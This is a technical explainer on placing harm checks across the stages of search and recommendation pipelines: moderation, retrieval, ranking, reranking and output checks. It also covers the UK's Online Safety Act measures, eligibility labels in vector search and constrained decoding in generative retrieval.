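# Where to Place Safety Checks in Search and Recommendation Pipelines

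## How a ranking pipeline works and what a safety check can do in it

Search engines, social media feeds, shopping sites and AI answer services hold far more material than anyone can look through, so on each visit they pick a few items to show. An item may be a post, video, product, web page or document. The services pick items with a ranking pipeline, a series of programs that each take a list, shorten or reorder it, and pass it on. A surface is a place where results appear, such as a home feed or a search page. One company can run many surfaces. On Instagram, they include the comments shown in the feed and the notifications ranked as important, according to Meta's engineering account *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

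A safety check is any step in the pipeline that keeps harmful items, such as scams, calls to violence or videos that teach self-starvation, away from users or makes them harder to come across. It usually relies on a harm classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a defined harmful class. Engineers can put a check almost anywhere in the pipeline. A check at the start covers every item, but it runs before anyone has asked for anything, so it has little to go on besides the item itself. A check at the end can also use information about who is asking, what they asked for and what else is on the screen, but it covers only the few items that earlier stages let through.

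### Why the work comes in stages

Ranking pipelines search very large collections under tight time limits. Meta's *The AI behind unconnected content recommendations on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) puts the number of posts from outside a user's own network at tens of billions. In the American antitrust case against Google, a lawyer suggested that the company's search index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, and the engineer testifying answered "maybe", according to the transcript in The Capitol Forum's *USA v Google* (2023). *MUSE* (2025), a paper on modelling users' long-term interests, gives the typical time limit for a whole request as a few hundred milliseconds.

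An accurate model cannot score a collection of that size in that time. If it needs a tenth of a millisecond per item, a thousand items take a tenth of a second and a billion take about 28 hours. Using more machines shortens the wait, but each request then costs more. So engineers first use a fast, rough model to narrow the collection, and the accurate model scores only what is left.

The idea is fairly old. Wang, Lin and Metzler (2011) developed it for search in *A cascade ranking model for efficient ranked retrieval*, and "cascade" is still a common name for the arrangement. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington and Adams (2016) described how YouTube used one neural network to find candidate videos and another to rank them, and they already called this two-stage split "classic".

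Ranking in stages can discard good candidates. *OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that takes in up to 16,000 advertisements per request, cuts them to 2,000 and then to 400. Every advertisement goes through the first layer of a neural network, but only the 2,000 left after the first cut go through the rest. This design kept 91.1% of the revenue gain that running the full network on every candidate would have brought, and it needed 36.7% fewer machines than the older models it replaced. The other 9% of the gain was presumably lost because the first layer removed some good advertisements, and the paper notes that "candidates filtered out early cannot be recovered downstream."

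Some newer systems have no separate stages. OneRec, which Kou and colleagues discuss, generates recommendations with a single model. They think a complete switch to this design would be too costly for advertising, because bidding, candidate filtering and business rules are tightly bound up with the existing stages. In their own system, the business rules run only at the cut from 16,000 to 2,000 candidates, and the cut to 400 is based on score alone. A safety check may well also run between two stages, so a team that merges them has to find another place for any rules or checks that ran there.

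### One request from start to finish

Moderation is the first stage, and most of it happens before a user makes a request. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a typical pipeline from company posts, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. In their account, a platform usually moderates once, removing the same items for all users, while every later stage is specific to one user. Automated filters do most of the moderation. Depending on the category of harm, a filter may remove an item from the pool or flag it so that it ranks lower later. Some platforms also moderate at several points in the pipeline.

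When someone opens Explore, Instagram's section for discovering new photos and videos, the first stage fetches up to 1,500 items, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026). This stage is called candidate generation, or retrieval among search engineers. Some items come from authors the user has engaged with before, and others resemble media the user has engaged with. Together they form the candidate pool, and later stages can show only items from it. Candidate generation has to use little computation, and Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that it does not involve in-depth analysis of the items.

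Ranking follows, in two passes. A light model cuts the 1,500 to 100. An older engineering post, Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), explains that the company trains this light model to predict which items the heavy one would put at the top, so it works as a cheap imitation. The heavy model then estimates how likely the user is to click, like or save each of the remaining items, among other things, and a formula turns the estimates into one score:

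score = a × p_click + b × p_like − c × p_less + further terms of the same kind

Each p is a predicted probability, and a, b and c are weights that Meta's engineers choose. p_less is the probability that the user will ask for less of this kind of content, so it lowers the item's score. Platforms commonly add terms unrelated to engagement. Thorburn and colleagues mention "integrity signals", such as the probability that an item is low-quality news. A safety check can affect the score through these signals.

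Reranking then adjusts the sorted list. In the 2023 version of Explore, Meta could use integrity scores at this stage to remove items or move them down, and could apply rules such as not showing the same author twice in a row. The user sees the top of the adjusted list.

Other systems narrow their candidates in the same way, but with different numbers. A light model picks about 500 posts for Facebook's feed (Meta, *Facebook Feed AI system*) and about 700 for Instagram's (Meta, *Instagram Feed AI system*). LinkedIn starts from an index of more than a billion entries (Gupta, Beena and colleagues, 2026, *Connected Content Retriever*). It keeps only activity from the viewer's own network, which leaves tens of thousands of entries, and a light ranking model passes a few hundred of those to the main one.

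### How two-tower retrieval finds candidates

LinkedIn can use the viewer's network to select its first set of candidates. When no such network is available, many systems use a two-tower model, which Meta describes for Explore. The model has two neural networks. One turns facts about the user into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for an item. Training adjusts both networks until users' vectors are close to the vectors of items they engage with.

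A common measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first roughly tracking an interest in cycling and the second an interest in cooking. For a user at (0.8, 0.1), a cycling video at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. The video is the better match and goes into the candidate pool. Real vectors are longer, and their individual numbers seldom have such a clear meaning.

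The method is fast because each network runs without the other's input. Meta can compute the item vectors ahead of time in a daily batch and store them in an index built for nearest-neighbour search. When a request arrives, the system computes one user vector and looks up the items closest to it, without scanning the whole collection.

Because of that independence, the model also can't use facts about the pair, such as how often this user has watched this author. Meta says these facts are usually the most powerful. *All Roads Lead to Rome*, a survey by Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), reports that engineers often leave context and any features that combine user and item out of candidate generation in general, to save computation.

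In a two-tower model, a high dot product predicts only engagement, not whether an item is safe. If a user has watched several extreme dieting videos, another one will match well, and nothing will hold it back unless someone has removed it from the index or built a separate check.

### What each stage has to work with

Gupta and colleagues sort the inputs to LinkedIn's light ranking model into three groups that are useful well beyond LinkedIn: facts about the item, such as its popularity and content; facts about the request, mostly about the viewer; and facts about the relationship between the viewer and the author, such as how recently one reacted to the other's posts. A fourth group, the other items on the list, becomes available only near the end of the pipeline. Ranking models often score each candidate on its own, as in the feed code that X has published, but reranking can treat the list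 as a whole. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of models that estimate how candidates influence one another.

| Stage | Items coming in | Information available | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The whole collection | The item, its author, any reports about it | Minutes or longer; usually runs once per item, outside any request |
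| Candidate generation | Millions to billions | Item data prepared in advance; the user or query | Hundredths of a second |
| Ranking | Hundreds to tens of thousands | All of that, plus the history between this user and this item or author | Around a tenth of a second for a light first pass |
| Reranking | Tens to hundreds | All of that, plus the other items on the list | Whatever remains of a few hundred milliseconds |

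The times for individual stages come from particular systems. Meta reports narrowing billions of posts to a few hundred in tens of milliseconds, and LinkedIn requires its light ranking model to finish within 120 milliseconds for 99% of requests.

The missing information matters a good deal for relevance. Gupta and colleagues measured their light model's recall, which is the share of the main ranker's top ten that the light model also put in its own top ten. Recall fell by 7.86% when they removed the viewer-author facts, and facts about the content did not make up for the loss. For harm, the importance of the missing information depends on the kind of harm. A known piece of malware is dangerous whoever receives it, while a post about fasting may be harmless to most readers and bad for a few.

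Search differs from a feed mainly in having a query. The query is strong evidence of what someone wants, but it arrives only with the request, so earlier checks can't use it. The funnel is much the same. *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search* describes a design in which a first model scores all documents on a reduced set of features, and a second applies the full set to the best of them.

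According to Meta, Facebook applies safety checks at different points in its feed and its search. The feed leaves out flagged posts when it gathers its inventory, and applies what Meta calls integrity processes around the step that selects about 500 posts. Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* describes a system that gathers eligible results, scores and narrows them, and then applies integrity processes to all results. A plausible reason for checking later in search is that the same page can be a fine result for one query and a bad one for another.

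An AI answer service that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a stage after the search, in which a language model writes an answer from the documents found. The user may read only this answer, and it can be harmful even when none of the documents is, for instance if the model combines harmless passages into dangerous instructions. Such a service can therefore add an output check, which examines the generated text before the user sees it.

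### What a check can do with an item

Exclusion keeps an item out of the results entirely and can happen at any stage. An eligibility rule decides whether an item may enter the candidate pool. Excluding items late leaves gaps in the list that the system has to fill with other candidates, a step engineers call backfill.

Demotion lowers an item's score or position without removing it, but an early demotion can have the same effect as exclusion if a later stage shortens the list. An item that drops from place 90 to place 110 in the final list is still available to anyone who scrolls far enough. If the same drop happens just before the list is cut to 100 items, the item won't appear in the results for that request.

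A hold excludes a suspect item until someone has reviewed it. Human review takes far longer than the few hundred milliseconds available for a request, so the request that triggered the hold must proceed without the item, and the reviewer's decision affects only later requests.

Replacement shows selected content in the item's place, such as a crisis line number instead of a post about suicide methods. Refusal means writing no answer at all, and it applies mostly to AI answer services. It is the bluntest of these actions because the user also loses the harmless part of the answer.

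### Counting a check's mistakes

If a collection of 100,000 items contains 1,000 harmful ones, the prevalence, or harmful share, is 1%. A check that stops 900 of those harmful items has a catch rate of 90%. If it also wrongly stops 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless items, its false positive rate is 2%.

More than two thirds of the 2,880 items the check stops are harmless, even though both rates sound respectable, because harmless items are so much more common. If prevalence were 10%, the check would stop 9,000 harmful items and 1,800 harmless ones at the same rates, so only one stopped item in six would be a mistake. This matters for placement because the candidate pool for a request can hold a much larger or smaller share of harmful items than the whole collection. A check that works tolerably at one stage may therefore stop too many harmless items at another. The combined effect of several checks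 in a row is harder to calculate because they may miss the same items.

Prevalence can also be measured by views, and the two figures may differ widely. Suppose the 100,000 items would draw a million views a day without any check, including 50,000 views of harmful items. Prevalence is then 1% by items and 5% by views. The catch rate also depends on whether it counts items or views. If one of the 100 harmful items the check missed is a video that draws 30,000 of the harmful views, a check that caught 90% of harmful items has prevented at most 40% of harmful views.

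## Matching each kind of harm to an action and a stage

Before a team can place a safety check, it has to know what information the check will need. One way to find out is to imagine a human reviewer who sees only a single item. The reviewer could decide at once about an image of child sexual abuse, but would need to know who will see a casino advertisement before deciding about it. A check needs the same facts as the reviewer, so it cannot work before the stage where those facts become available.

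This way of sorting can put material on the same topic, such as violence, self-harm or fraud, into different groups. For example, a post urging readers to kill themselves and a page listing drug doses both relate to suicide. A reviewer can judge the post by reading it, but the page is dangerous only for a few of the people who look it up. A team that assigns all suicide-related material to one stage will handle one of the two badly.

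### Harms that show in the item alone

A known image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever receives it, so the moderation stage can deal with it once, at upload. The usual method is hash matching. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a ministerial statement to the British Parliament, describes this as comparing content with a database of known illegal material. The lookup is fast because the program compares short codes computed from the files. Exclusion is the only fitting action, because the image is as illegal at position 500 in a feed as it is at the top.

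A new abuse image has no entry in the database, so a harm classifier has to estimate what it shows, and the estimate can be wrong. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a set of decisions by the UK's communications regulator, recommends that certain services use both hash matching for known images and detection technology for images nobody has identified before. Both methods need only the item, so both can run at moderation. But a near-certain match justifies excluding the item immediately, while a middling classifier score is a better reason to hold it for a reviewer to decide. The choice of action therefore depends on how certain the result is and how bad the harm would be, as well as on the stage.

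### Harms that depend on the viewer or the query

Gambling advertisements are legal for adults in many countries, so a platform can't remove them for everyone at moderation. A check that protects children depends on both whether the item promotes gambling and whether the viewer is a child. Moderation can label the item in advance, and the platform usually has the viewer's age, or an estimate of it, before the request begins. Candidate generation is therefore the earliest stage where the platform can apply the check. The appropriate action is to exclude the item for that viewer only, using an eligibility rule based on the label and the age.

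Such a check can fail when the platform is wrong about either fact. Suppose the platform recognises 95% of its child users as children, and its classifier recognises 90% of gambling items. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the check stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the gambling items that would have reached a child. Improving the classifier alone cannot raise that figure above 95%.

Other facts about viewers are much less certain than age. A platform might infer from someone's viewing history that they are struggling with an eating disorder, and it will sometimes be wrong. Lowering the ranking scores of harmful items suits such a guess, because a viewer the platform has misjudged can still find them further down.

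In search, whether a page is dangerous can depend on the query. A page of drug doses is useful to nurses and parents but dangerous for someone planning an overdose. Suppose 10,000 people a month reach the page from search and 50 are in crisis. Excluding the page at moderation would also take it away from the other 9,950, who had good reason to read it.

When the wording of a query reveals a crisis, the search engine can act before it retrieves anything. The appropriate action is to replace harmful results, such as a page about drug doses, with a crisis line number. A detailed judgement of whether a particular page is harmful for a particular query has to wait until ranking, because two-tower retrieval processes the query and the page separately.

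Many dangerous queries look ordinary, though. A nurse and a person in crisis may both type the name of a painkiller followed by "maximum dose", and no stage can distinguish them from those words alone. A search engine can still show a crisis hotline number above the normal results. This takes up only a line of the nurse's screen, whereas hiding the page could keep the nurse from finding the right dose for a patient. When no stage has the information needed to judge a harm, it is usually better to choose an action that does little damage if it is wrong.

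### Harms that appear only in the assembled result

Two cleaning products may each be safe alone but give off toxic gas when mixed. A shop that recommends them as a set encourages a buyer to use them together. A large shop can't practically check every pair in advance, because a million products form about 500 billion pairs. A list of 50 recommendations contains only 1,225 pairs, so a reranker can check them all while the customer waits.

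To catch products that are dangerous together, the reranker needs a hazard label on each product and a table of labels that must not appear together. With 100 labels, the table has 4,950 pairs of different labels, which safety staff can fill in by hand. When the reranker finds a forbidden pair, it can remove the lower-ranked product and replace it with another. If the customer is already viewing one of the products, that product is known when the request begins, so candidate generation can leave out anything dangerous to combine with it.

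In a feed filled with dieting videos, the harm also comes from the combination, but it builds up through repetition. One video about cutting calories is ordinary, but hundreds in a week may contribute to an eating disorder in a vulnerable teenager. Removing all dieting videos would be excessive, so the fitting action is to cap their number, which the reranker does by demoting the surplus.

A cap on a single list doesn't limit how much a viewer sees in total. If the cap is two dieting videos per twenty-item list and a teenager loads thirty lists in a day, the feed can still show sixty. The cap has to count what the viewer has already seen over days, and preferably across surfaces, so the reranker needs a running total as well as the current list.

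In an AI answer service, harmful content may first appear when the model writes the answer. Suppose one accurate page reports that a manufacturer has recalled its older child car seat, and another reports that the newer seat did well in a crash test. A language model that confuses the two may write that the recalled seat did well. No check on the pages can find this false claim, and excluding either page would remove true and useful information. Only an output check can assess the claim, by comparing the finished sentence with its source pages. If the pages don't support the claim, the service can replace the sentence, or refuse to answer if the error affects the whole answer.

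| Information needed | Example | Earliest stage that can judge it | Fitting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | Known abuse image | Moderation | Exclusion for everyone |
| The item, with doubt | Suspected new abuse image | Moderation | Hold until reviewed |
| Item and viewer | Gambling shown to a child | Candidate generation | Exclusion for that viewer |
| Item and query | Drug doses for someone in crisis | Before retrieval if the query is explicit; otherwise ranking | Replacement, or a crisis number above the results |
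| Several items at once | Products dangerous together | Reranking | Exclusion of one product, then backfill |
| Several items over time | Feed filled with dieting videos | Reranking, with a record of past views | Demotion above a cap |
| Generated text | False claim built from accurate pages | Output check | Replacement or refusal |

The table gives the earliest possible stage for each harm, which may not be the best one. A later stage may have better evidence, and a severe harm may justify checks at several stages.

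### How UK law sorts harms

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services responsible for protecting users from illegal content, and children from a wider range of harmful content. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures, and a platform that adopts them counts as complying with the corresponding duties. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*, which covers platforms where people see what other users post, also allows a platform to choose other measures. The platform must then record how those measures meet its duties and have particular regard to free expression and privacy.

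The Act sorts content harmful to children by severity, and Ofcom (2026) summarised the two main groups in a news release. The first, which the Act calls primary priority content, covers pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Services must not make it available to under-18s at all. The second, priority content, includes abusive and violent material and dangerous challenges. Services must not push it to children in their feeds.

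Under the children's code, platforms should exclude primary priority content, the most harmful kind, from children's feeds and demote priority content so that it is less prominent there. Ofcom gave its reason for concentrating on feeds in its 2024 consultation on the code, where it called recommender systems "children's main pathway to harm online".

The first feed measure is titled "excluding potential primary priority content". Because of the word "potential", a platform can't wait for a moderator to confirm that a video promotes self-harm. It has to act on signs that the video may do so, which means choosing a threshold and accepting some false positives. It also has to know which viewers are children, and for some services with recommender systems Ofcom recommends "highly effective age assurance", meaning age checks that meet criteria in the code.

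These feed measures fall mostly in the table's row for item and viewer. The law is less suited to combinations of items. According to the code, two of the Act's child safety duties, in sections 12(3) and 12(9), cover content only where the risk comes from "the nature of the content (rather than the fact of its dissemination)". They clearly cover a video promoting an eating disorder, but probably not a feed of ordinary dieting videos that is harmful mainly because there are so many. The limit does not apply to section 12(2), the broader duty to manage the risks a platform has identified to children, so a cap on dieting videos could help a platform meet that duty. The legal case for a cap is still less direct than the case for excluding a self-harm video.

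An Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect, according to the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in the hearing transcript *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The finding covers all the duties together, so we can't tell from it whether the feed measures are badly designed or platforms have applied them badly.

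### Holding suspected illegal content

Illegal content can spread widely before anyone has established that it is illegal. In June 2025, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* proposed that platforms hold back material with signs of illegality from recommendations "unless and until it has been reviewed". This hold would protect users of all ages. Ofcom cited the violent riots after the 2024 Southport murders and the livestreaming of terrorist attacks as examples of what it wanted to prevent.

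According to a consultation response by the consumer group Which? (2025), the proposal covered content connected with offences of hate, terrorism, suicide and foreign interference, on services with a recommender system and a medium or high risk of at least one of these. Which? wanted Ofcom to add fraud. It cited deepfake advertisements in which the journalist Martin Wolf appeared to promote an investment group. By the time Wolf notified Meta, 106,627 users had seen them.

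On 16 November 2026 Ofcom adopted a narrower measure. In its summary of the decision, Ofcom recommends that certain providers "take action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds". In a ministerial statement the same day, Murray, the minister responsible for online safety, wrote that the measures would protect child users from suspected illegal content in feeds "while it is assessed". This describes the hold more clearly than Ofcom's wording, which on its own might cover only content that a moderator has already judged illegal.

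Ofcom's summary gives no reason for leaving out adults and doesn't list the offences the final measure covers. Ofcom presents protecting children as the main theme of the whole package, which may be part of the reason. A hold on adults' feeds would also delay far more lawful speech.

The measure is not yet in force. Parliament received the amended codes on 16 November and has 40 days to object. If neither House does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. The 40 days exclude long recesses such as the Christmas break, so the measure is unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, lists the amendments to the illegal content code for user-to-user platforms as "under deliberation".

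In all these formulations, Ofcom and the minister say what must not appear in a feed but don't mention candidate generation, ranking or reranking, so platforms can choose where to put the check. The narrowing still affects that choice. Under the 2025 proposal, a platform could have marked a suspect post once at moderation and kept it out of the feed's index for everyone. Under the 2026 version, it also needs to know the viewer's age, so the check can't run before candidate generation unless the platform decides to protect adults too. Protecting everyone would be simpler to build but would hold back more lawful posts.

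### What a hold costs lawful speech

A hold restricts posts on suspicion, and most of the posts it restricts may be lawful. Suppose users upload a million posts a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and the classifier catches 90% of the illegal posts but also flags 2% of the lawful ones. It flags 900 illegal posts and 19,980 lawful ones, so about 96% of the posts on hold are lawful. If a reviewer can assess 500 posts a day, the platform needs 42 reviewers to keep up. With fewer, the queue grows every day and a temporary hold can last for weeks.

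A stricter threshold reduces these mistakes but makes the classifier miss more. Which? described a trial in which an automated system checked 6,357 advertisements for warning signs, such as a promise of guaranteed returns, and flagged 186. People reviewed 100 of the flagged advertisements and found only 9% wrongly flagged. But human reviewers working without the system found warning signs in 43% of a sample of 1,319. If risky advertisements were equally common in both sets, the system found only about 6% of them, though this figure is rough because the two samples may well have differed. Even so, the low error rate among flagged advertisements is weak evidence that a hold can be both accurate and thorough.

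Delay matters most for news. Suppose a feed would show a video to 1,000 people in its first hour and the hourly audience would then keep doubling, for a total of 255,000 people over eight hours. An eight-hour hold would prevent nearly all of the harm from a video that incites a riot. But it would also take that audience away from a witness's lawful recording of police violence, and many of those people won't be interested the next day. A platform can reduce this loss by treating the video as new when the hold ends, so that the ranking model doesn't rank it lower for its age.

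Defenders of the hold can reply that people can still open the post from the author's profile, follow a link to it or find it by searching. The official wording partly supports this. Ofcom's 2025 proposal restricts what platforms recommend, and the 2026 decision and the minister's statement both refer to feeds. None of them calls for removing a suspected post from the rest of the service, but none guarantees that it will stay there, and a platform may take it down under its own rules.

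The reply is stronger after the narrowing, because adults can still receive suspected posts in their feeds. It also works better for an author with many followers than for a witness with twelve, whose video almost no one will find without a recommendation. It fails for primary priority content when the users are children, because the Act requires services to keep that material from them everywhere. For other posts, a platform can make the reply true by applying the hold only to recommendations and leaving profiles, direct links and search results unchanged.

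## Excluding items before they can be retrieved

A platform can judge an item once and keep it out of the candidate pool on every later request by storing an eligibility label with it. The label records whether the system may recommend the item and to whom. The UK's planned hold on suspected illegal posts could work this way, with a label that expires after review. Reading a label takes almost no time, but the label is only as accurate as the original judgement, and it works only if every program that finds candidates checks it.

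### From upload to label

TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, describes automated systems that examine each video before it appears on the platform. They compare it with hash lists of known child sexual abuse images, and classifiers analyse its pictures, sound and text for violations of TikTok's rules. The classifiers also look for material that may stay on the platform but doesn't meet the standards of the For You feed, where TikTok recommends videos.

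TikTok's system automatically removes a video when it is highly confident that the video breaks the rules. Doubtful cases go to human moderators, who either remove the video or post it. A video that draws many views may go back to moderators later, so its label can change long after upload.

The filing doesn't explain how TikTok stores these decisions. A useful record needs more than a yes or no. For a dieting video, it might read "search: yes; feed: adults only; reason: body image; decided by: classifier, version 7", with a date. Each candidate source (a program that proposes items for the pool) then either checks the record or searches an index that already leaves out barred items. If version 7 turns out to have mislabeled cooking videos as dieting videos, engineers can use the version number to find the affected labels and reverse them.

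### What platforms host but don't recommend

Users don't choose the accounts behind recommended posts, and platforms give this as a reason to hold such posts to a higher standard. Facebook's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) made the company's standards public and noted that the barred content "is still allowed on our platforms". The version that Instagram published for its own users, as it stood in April 2024, shows how the company divides a topic between removal and exclusion from recommendations:

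| Topic | Instagram removes | Instagram hosts but may not recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Posts that encourage it; graphic images | Posts that discuss it |
| Violence | Graphic violence | Scenes such as people fighting |
| Sex | Adult nudity and sexual activity | Suggestive pictures, such as see-through clothing |
| Regulated goods | Attempts to sell most of them | Promotion of tobacco, vaping or pharmaceutical drugs |
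| False claims | Misinformation that could cause physical harm or suppress voting | Claims that fact-checkers have found false |

In July 2026 Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still named these guidelines as the company's baseline for recommendations.

TikTok has a similar list of topics that can make a video ineligible for the For You feed, including disordered eating, dangerous challenges, gambling, graphic content and misinformation. People can still find an ineligible video through search or on the creator's profile, although TikTok may also make some of this material harder to find in search. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' terms, recorded the same basic arrangement in August. In its *Community Guidelines* (2026), TikTok announced a new version for 24 September, so individual categories may have changed since.

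Some of these rules have little to do with safety. Instagram also avoids recommending clickbait and giveaways, and in countries where TikTok runs its own shop, it bars livestreams that send viewers elsewhere to buy things. If a platform uses the same label for safety rules and other rules, it should record the reason for each exclusion so that its safety team can count how many items were barred for safety.

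A label can also depend on the creator. TikTok bars everything posted by under-16s from the For You feed, but not posts by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts. In July 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that these 16- and 17-year-olds' accounts don't meet the safety standards of EU law, partly because the feed can recommend their videos to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. A classifier that examines only the video for harm to viewers would miss possible harm to the person who made it.

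### Three ways to apply labels in vector search

Two-tower retrieval finds the items whose vectors are closest to the user's vector, and engineers must decide when to check the items' safety labels. Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, a paper from Google and YouTube, describe two traditional options: restricting the search beforehand or dropping ineligible items from the results. A third option is to check labels during the search.

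Filtering before the search suits labels that apply to everyone. Engineers leave barred items out of the index, so a search for 500 items returns 500 eligible ones. But if the platform rebuilds its index once a day, a video that a moderator bars just after the rebuild can keep appearing for almost 24 hours. Labels that depend on the viewer require a separate index for each group of viewers, so two age groups in 50 countries would require 100 indexes.

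Filtering after the search needs only one index, and the program can read each item's current label. But it may discard most of the items it fetched. If 10% of the nearest items are eligible, fetching 500 leaves about 50. To keep k items when a share s is eligible, the program has to fetch about k/s, which is 5,000 to keep 500 in this example. Even then, it falls short about half the time, because 500 is an average. If items were eligible independently of one another, fetching 5,500 would leave at least 500 about 99 times in 100. But similar videos tend to receive similar labels, so the safe margin is larger.

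The number of candidates left after filtering depends on the share of eligible videos near the user, which can differ greatly from the share in the whole collection. If 98% of all videos are eligible, fetching 511 would leave about 500 for an average user. But a teenager who has watched a lot of extreme dieting content has a vector close to other extreme dieting videos, of which perhaps only 10% are eligible. The same search would leave that teenager with about 51 candidates. The filter still removes every barred video, but the later stages have few candidates to choose from, and a test on average users wouldn't reveal the problem.

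Filtering during the search removes the need to guess in advance how many items to fetch. Many vector indexes link each item to a few similar ones, and the search follows these links towards the user's vector. The program can check the label of each item it visits. If it doesn't follow links through barred items, it may miss eligible items that lie beyond them. Following those links but leaving barred items out of the results lets it reach the eligible ones, but it has to visit more items. Extra links between eligible items shorten the search, but they take up memory, and the labels must be known when the index is built.

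Exclusions that apply to everyone work well in two steps. The index leaves out everything barred at the last rebuild, and a quick filter after the search removes whatever moderators have barred since. Few labels change in a day, so the filter seldom leaves a noticeable gap in the results.

### When a model writes the identifiers

Some newer systems replace vector search with generative retrieval, in which a model generates the identifier of each item it recommends, much as a chatbot generates words. Each item has a Semantic ID, a short series of tokens, and similar items tend to share their first tokens. Su and colleagues report that YouTube's identifiers have eight tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. That allows about 3 × 10²⁶ identifiers, but YouTube has at most about a billion videos to recommend, so almost every possible identifier matches no video. The model can generate one of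 these unused identifiers, or the identifier of a real video that the platform has barred.

Constrained decoding applies the eligibility rule while the model generates an item's identifier. Before each token, a program looks up which tokens can still lead to an eligible item and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If a filter instead discards ineligible identifiers after generation, the model may use up its computing time on items it can't show and return no valid recommendations.

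Suppose the only eligible items have the identifiers 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3. The first token must be 1 or 3, because no eligible identifier starts with 2. If the model picks 3, the next token must be 1, and the last can be 2 or 3. If a moderator later bars 3-1-3, the program removes that branch, and after 3-1 the model can write only 2. This branching list of permitted continuations is a trie.

Su and colleagues used constrained decoding on YouTube to limit one model to about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. Every video the model recommended was within the limit, and the checks took 0.25% of the model's running time. An older method that kept the trie in ordinary computer memory added 239% to the running time, mainly because the AI chip had to wait for an answer at every token. Another method saved space by storing the list in approximate form, but wrongly permitted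 2.1% of forbidden continuations. That error rate may be tolerable when the worst outcome is recommending an old video, but the method is a poor choice for excluding illegal material.

Constrained decoding achieved perfect compliance with a freshness rule, which depends on upload dates that a platform knows exactly. Harm labels are less certain. Even if constrained decoding enforces every label, the model can still recommend harmful videos that classifiers and moderators missed.

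A safety rule also permits far more items than the freshness rule did. The freshness rule's list of 20 million videos took up to 1.5 gigabytes of the chip's memory. At the same rate, a list of 100 million to a billion eligible videos would need roughly 7.5 to 75 gigabytes. It may use less memory to combine a short list of barred items with a trie of the whole catalogue, which the system needs anyway to avoid invented identifiers.

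In *LEGIT*, Fang, Liu and Saliba (2026) describe a way to exclude items before retrieval at Uber Eats, the food delivery service. They number all identifiers in order, so those with the same beginning fall in one continuous range. For each range, the program counts the eligible items and subtracts the blocked ones. If none remain, the model can't generate that beginning, so it never gets stuck partway through an identifier with no permitted ending.

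### Exclusion when one model replaces the stages

The Uber Eats model writes a whole results page in one pass, with 20 restaurants or shops and five items under each. It has no separate candidate pool from which to remove ineligible entries, so Fang and colleagues check eligibility at every token. A store must deliver to the customer's area, and each item must be on that store's menu.

They also tested the model without these checks. When they removed the delivery and menu rules, 99.7% of the stores and all of the items on its pages were invalid. When they also removed the trie, none of the stores existed, yet the pages still had the right format. These figures overstate how often a model would break a safety rule, because only a tiny fraction of all stores deliver to any one address, while most items on a platform are harmless. But they show that a model can break a rule on almost every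 line of a page that looks normal, so checking the format can't replace checking the page against the catalogue.

Rules that change with each request take longer to enforce. The fastest of 36 versions that Fang and colleagues tested took about 1.7 times as long per token as a model with no constraints, and a direct version took about five times as long. The YouTube rule was faster to enforce partly because its list was the same for every viewer. Labels that apply to everyone can also use a fixed list, but a rule that depends on the viewer's age needs either one list per age group or a check during the request. *GRACE* (2026) checks advertisements during the request. In addition to the usual check that an item exists, it checks that the item matches the request's targeting conditions.

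Using a single model also allows some checks to run earlier. Uber's list of blocked entries grows as the model generates the page, so once a restaurant from one chain appears, the model can't add another from the same chain. A shop could use the same method to block dangerous combinations of products, such as bleach and an acidic cleaner, instead of waiting until reranking.

### Side effects of forbidding identifiers

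More than one item may share an identifier. At Uber Eats, about ten menu items share each identifier, and the program allows an identifier if any of its items is eligible. Fang and colleagues point out that the system must then choose an eligible item when it turns the identifier back into a menu entry, a step they didn't test. On a video platform, a barred video could get through at this step even if the constraint worked as designed.

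Forbidding every identifier that includes a barred item would close this gap but exclude harmless items too. If 1% of items are barred and ten random items share each identifier, about 9.6% of identifiers include a barred item (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because similar items share identifiers and harmful ones would tend to group together. Checking the label again when the system looks up the item is more precise.

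The order of calculation can also change which harmless items appear, because these models usually keep several partial identifiers at once and compare their scores. *ZeroGR* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compares two ways of scoring. One calculates probabilities over all tokens and then removes the invalid ones, while the other removes the invalid tokens first and divides the full probability among the rest, which takes less computation. On a public set of film ratings, 99.9% of the items the two methods returned were the same.

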